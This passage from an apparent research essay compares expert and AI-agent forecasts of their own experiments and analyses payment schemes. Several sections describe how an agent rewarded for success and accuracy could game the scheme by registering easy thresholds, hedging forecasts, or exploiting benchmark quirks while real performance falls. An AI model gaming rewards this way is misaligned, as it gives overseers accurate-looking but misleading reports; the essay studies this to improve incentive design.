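Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 neurology experts to forecast three large trials that were about to close. Co-investigators and independent experts were similarly accurate, and Benjamin and colleagues add that the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. We would expect them to be more optimistic if a personal stake were the main cause of optimism. Three trials are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but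 the result suggests that a whole field can share high hopes. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023), in *Predicting clinical trial results*, reviewed the group's five studies and concluded that trials often surprise expert communities, although pooled forecasts often help predict which ones will succeed.

The survey gave investigators almost no motive to hedge, because a low forecast earned them nothing if the trial failed. Outside a survey, a low public forecast can offer some informal insurance, because failing after predicting a 40 percent chance of success is less embarrassing than failing after predicting 90 percent. The survey results therefore aren't evidence that researchers don't hedge when they have a motive to.

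### Six models forecasting their own experiments

Kanke's research agents had even less reason to misreport. Each agent gave its forecasts after registering five experiments that it could no longer change. It knew that all five would run, so a high forecast couldn't help get an experiment approved. A separate system ran the experiments without seeing the forecasts, so the agent also couldn't put more or less effort into them after forecasting.

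The agents' average Brier score was 0.192. Using the success rate for the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents could partly predict their own results. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five registrations, did almost as well. The agents' average score was better by 0.006, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

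In Kanke's study, the agent's private knowledge helped its forecasts little, which is encouraging for the design with a separate forecaster. The averaged probabilities of six outside models scored 0.179, better than the agent's own forecasts. However, the agents could only read papers and code before forecasting and had no pilot results, and each registration had to contain everything the separate system needed. An agent that had already tried part of the experiment would probably know more than its registration contained.

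GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave forecasts that were too high on average, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The first four models had success rates (how often the events they forecast occurred) of 38 percent or less, and the two Claude models had rates of 48 and 55 percent. This pattern would appear if forecasts varied less between models than success rates did, even if no model was inclined to overrate or underrate its own work.

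Agents seem more consistently overconfident when someone else defines success. Kanke cites work from 2025 and 2026 by Barkan and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues, who found that agents overestimated their chances of success on coding tasks with clear criteria.

### Agents that set their own bar

Much of the difference in success rates came from the thresholds. Among experiments the auditors considered sound, the registered event occurred in 25 percent of those by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and 52 percent of those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT models required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold in 122 of their 140 registrations. The Claude models did so in only 5 of 135, and mostly required just the measured value to pass.

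Suppose an agent's forecast of a measured improvement is a normal distribution with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement will have a standard error of 2.5. Under this forecast, the measured improvement has a 95 percent chance of being above zero. It has only a 51 percent chance of reaching 4.9 points, the level needed for the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval to be above zero.

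Strictness is only part of the explanation. GPT-6 Luna registered a plain threshold for 54 of its 70 experiments, but only 29 percent of its events occurred. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also together proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way reviewers found non-obvious. Events in such experiments occurred less often.

When a designer pays for both forecasts and results, an agent can earn more without lying by choosing the threshold. The table shows the payoffs for the same agent, which expects an improvement of 5 points, give or take 3, and receives the quadratic score plus a success reward of 1. The agent reports honestly in every row.

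| Registered threshold | Chance of success | Average forecast score | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement above 8 points | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Improvement above 5 points | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Improvement above 2 points | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| Loss of no more than 1 point | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 |

Without a success reward, the agent would earn as much from a threshold of 8 points as from one of 2, because it can predict the outcome equally well in both cases. With the reward, it earns much more from the easier threshold of 2. Below 5 points, lowering the threshold further raises both the agent's chance of success and its forecast score.

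A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because the agent never misstates its belief. Risk aversion strengthens the incentive, since an easy threshold also removes most of the risk. An agent that is nearly certain of success has little risk left to hedge, so it reports a forecast close to its true belief. An auditor would find accurate, well-calibrated forecasts and a long list of successes, and might take them as evidence that the payment scheme was working.

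Kanke's agents received no such payments, but the study's averages show which agents the scheme would have favored. Each total below is the success rate plus the average quadratic score, assuming that payment would not have changed the thresholds or the forecasts. The second column gives the share of proposals that model judges rated sound, valuable and new.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new | Events that occurred | Average forecast score | Average total, B = 1 |
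|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 55% | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 48% | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11% | 38% | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 30% | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 20% | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 29% | 0.75 | 1.04 |

Muse Spark 1.3 had the smallest share of good proposals but would have earned more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the largest. Paying only for forecasts would have put GPT-6 Astra first, partly because its strict thresholds made it fairly safe to predict failure.

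Fixing the threshold before the forecast, as Kanke did, stops an agent from changing the threshold to match its prediction, but the agent can still choose one that is easy to meet. The instructions discouraged this by telling agents that an experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance, but an agent paid for success would have a reason to ignore them. It is safer for the user to set the threshold after reading the proposal. A critic may also help. When Kanke had several copies of a model work as a team, with one criticizing the drafts, the teams used confidence bounds more often and gave lower probabilities.

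The designer could also pay for something other than the registered event. Reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the 234 sound experiments whose event did not occur, usually because it counted against the hypothesis. They found it inconclusive in a fifth of the 135 sound experiments whose event did occur. A success reward would therefore have paid nothing for about 117 informative experiments and paid in full for about 27 inconclusive ones.

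Rewarding informative evidence would also weaken the motive to hedge. If an experiment has an 80 percent chance of being informative when it succeeds and a 50 percent chance when it fails, the agent's reward depends much less on success. The risk-averse agent of the running example, with a belief of 0.7 and a = 1, would report 0.59 under this scheme, compared with 0.47 when the reward is for success alone. The remaining difference from 0.7 comes mostly from the risk in the forecast score. Someone would still have to judge what counts as informative, and the agent might learn to please that judge.

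### Predicted ranges in *The Little Scientist*

Smith's agent forecast a number instead of a yes-or-no event. The agent was revising an algorithm that searched for recurring patterns in DNA, and before each change it wrote down the range it expected the algorithm's score to fall in. Smith tested five versions of the agent that kept this step. Depending on the version, the score fell inside the range 32 to 61 percent of the time. In four of the five versions, most misses were below the range, and in the fifth they were split evenly between above and below. The predictions did not improve during a run.

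These percentages are hard to interpret alone because, as Smith describes the procedure, the agent did not state how likely the result was to fall within its range. If the agent meant the range to contain the result half the time, it would be well calibrated if 50 percent of results fell inside. The direction of the misses is more informative, and it suggests that the agent was optimistic.

In *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model forecast the effects of 144 planned changes to machine learning models and gave ranges that should have contained the result 80 percent of the time. They contained it 51 percent of the time. When the model also read an agent's explanation of why the change should work, its ranges became 21 percent wider but contained the result only 49 percent of the time.

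They scored each range with a penalty that works like a proper scoring rule:

penalty = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Raising the top of the range by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but subtracts ten times as much if the result is above the new top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a result above the range falls to 10 percent. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 10 percent on each side. An agent therefore can't improve its expected score by giving an uninformatively wide range.

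The formula also implies how hedging would appear in numerical forecasts. If a risk-averse agent earns more when the result is higher, a penalty hurts it most when the result is low. It would therefore lower both ends of its range, and most results outside the range would fall above it. Most of the misses by Smith's agent fell below its range instead. The agent earned nothing for its predictions, so these misses suggest it was optimistic without being paid for its forecasts, and they provide little evidence of how it would respond to payment.

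### Whether scoring predictions creates a second target

Smith doubts that judging agents on their predictions would help, arguing that it would give them a second proxy to optimize, with no guaranteed link to the quality of their algorithms. The evidence comes from agents that improved their algorithms on a small artificial benchmark. Smith later ran those algorithms on real genomic data. In one run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the benchmark score kept rising. Smith never rewarded predictions, so this is an argument by analogy.

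The analogy holds only in part. An agent can raise its benchmark score by exploiting quirks of the test, but under a proper scoring rule, no forecast for a given experiment scores better on average than the honest one. However, the agent can exploit its choice of experiment. If it is rewarded only for accuracy, it could leave its code almost unchanged and predict a narrow range around the current score. Smith's objection is sound for such an agent, and adding a reward for success addresses it. Damani and colleagues showed that the two rewards can work together, though their models were answering questions, not choosing experiments.

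Smith's figures suggest that prediction accuracy was only weakly related to algorithm quality. The version whose predictions were right 61 percent of the time reached an average best score of 0.861 on the artificial test. The version that was right 32 percent of the time reached 0.857, and one that was right 49 percent of the time reached 0.803.

Smith also concludes that agents can't predict results accurately even with a description of the problem and a history of their past predictions, which is too pessimistic for stronger models with more to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave records of 34 to 536 earlier experiments from the same research setting to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the effects of new changes. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77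 with them. Smith used an older model, GLM-4.7, in runs built around 15 evaluated attempts.

Better predictions also led to better choices of experiment. In one test, Wang and colleagues had the model pick three of sixteen candidate changes. With the records, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate fell by 58 percent on average. This improvement came from better information, and no reward depended on the predictions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether rewarding accuracy would make an agent seek out such information.

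### Predictions about one's own ideas

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether authorship alone makes models expect too much of their own ideas. Three models wrote and implemented 288 ideas for changing machine learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models, including those three, then predicted the score after each change.

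Models showed no favoritism toward their own ideas. After adjustment for the quality of the ideas and each model's general optimism, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.08). The predicting model saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the proposed code change. None of this identified the author, and the prediction had no consequences. The test therefore rules out a strong preference for the kind of ideas a model itself generates, but an agent that knows a project is its own could still be more optimistic about it.

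Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a score rose by 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information should show the same pattern, since unusually large changes are partly unpredictable, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the models were cautious.

A user who has only the prediction needs to know how much the actual score changes for a given predicted change, which is the opposite comparison. That slope equals the share of variance explained divided by the slope Bansal and colleagues report. It is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21, or 0.62, for Kimi K3, the least accurate model. An extra standard deviation of predicted improvement therefore brought less than one standard deviation of actual improvement. By this measure, the models'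 predictions were too extreme. They overstated losses as well as gains, so this isn't optimism, but a user who runs only the ideas with the highest predictions will usually get smaller gains than predicted.

### Hedging on top of optimism

These records show what forecasters reported, but not what they believed. Investigators forecast 60 percent success and 43 percent of trials succeeded, but we can't tell from this how many investigators privately expected 43 percent. The AI records have the same gap. Nobody rewarded these agents for their forecasts or their results, although earlier training may have made them prefer success.

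Their errors therefore provide a baseline for measuring hedging. If an agent normally forecasts 10 points too high but only 5 points too high once payment begins, it may have lowered its forecasts by 5 points to hedge, even though they are still too high. The baseline has to come from the same model, since Kanke's models erred in different directions. The thresholds for success also have to stay the same, because payment could change how an agent defines success as well as how it forecasts success.

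The investigators' figures show how misleading the paid forecasts could be without such a baseline. Suppose an investigator sincerely gives a trial a 60 percent chance of success, the average forecast in the survey, when the real chance is 43 percent. If a funder pays this investigator the quadratic score plus a success reward of 1, and the investigator has the risk aversion of the running example, the hedging formula gives a report of 40 percent. The funder would see a nearly accurate forecast and might conclude that paying for accuracy had cured the optimism. If the investigator later came to believe 43 percent, the report would fall to 30 percent, so the forecast would become less accurate even though the belief was now correct.
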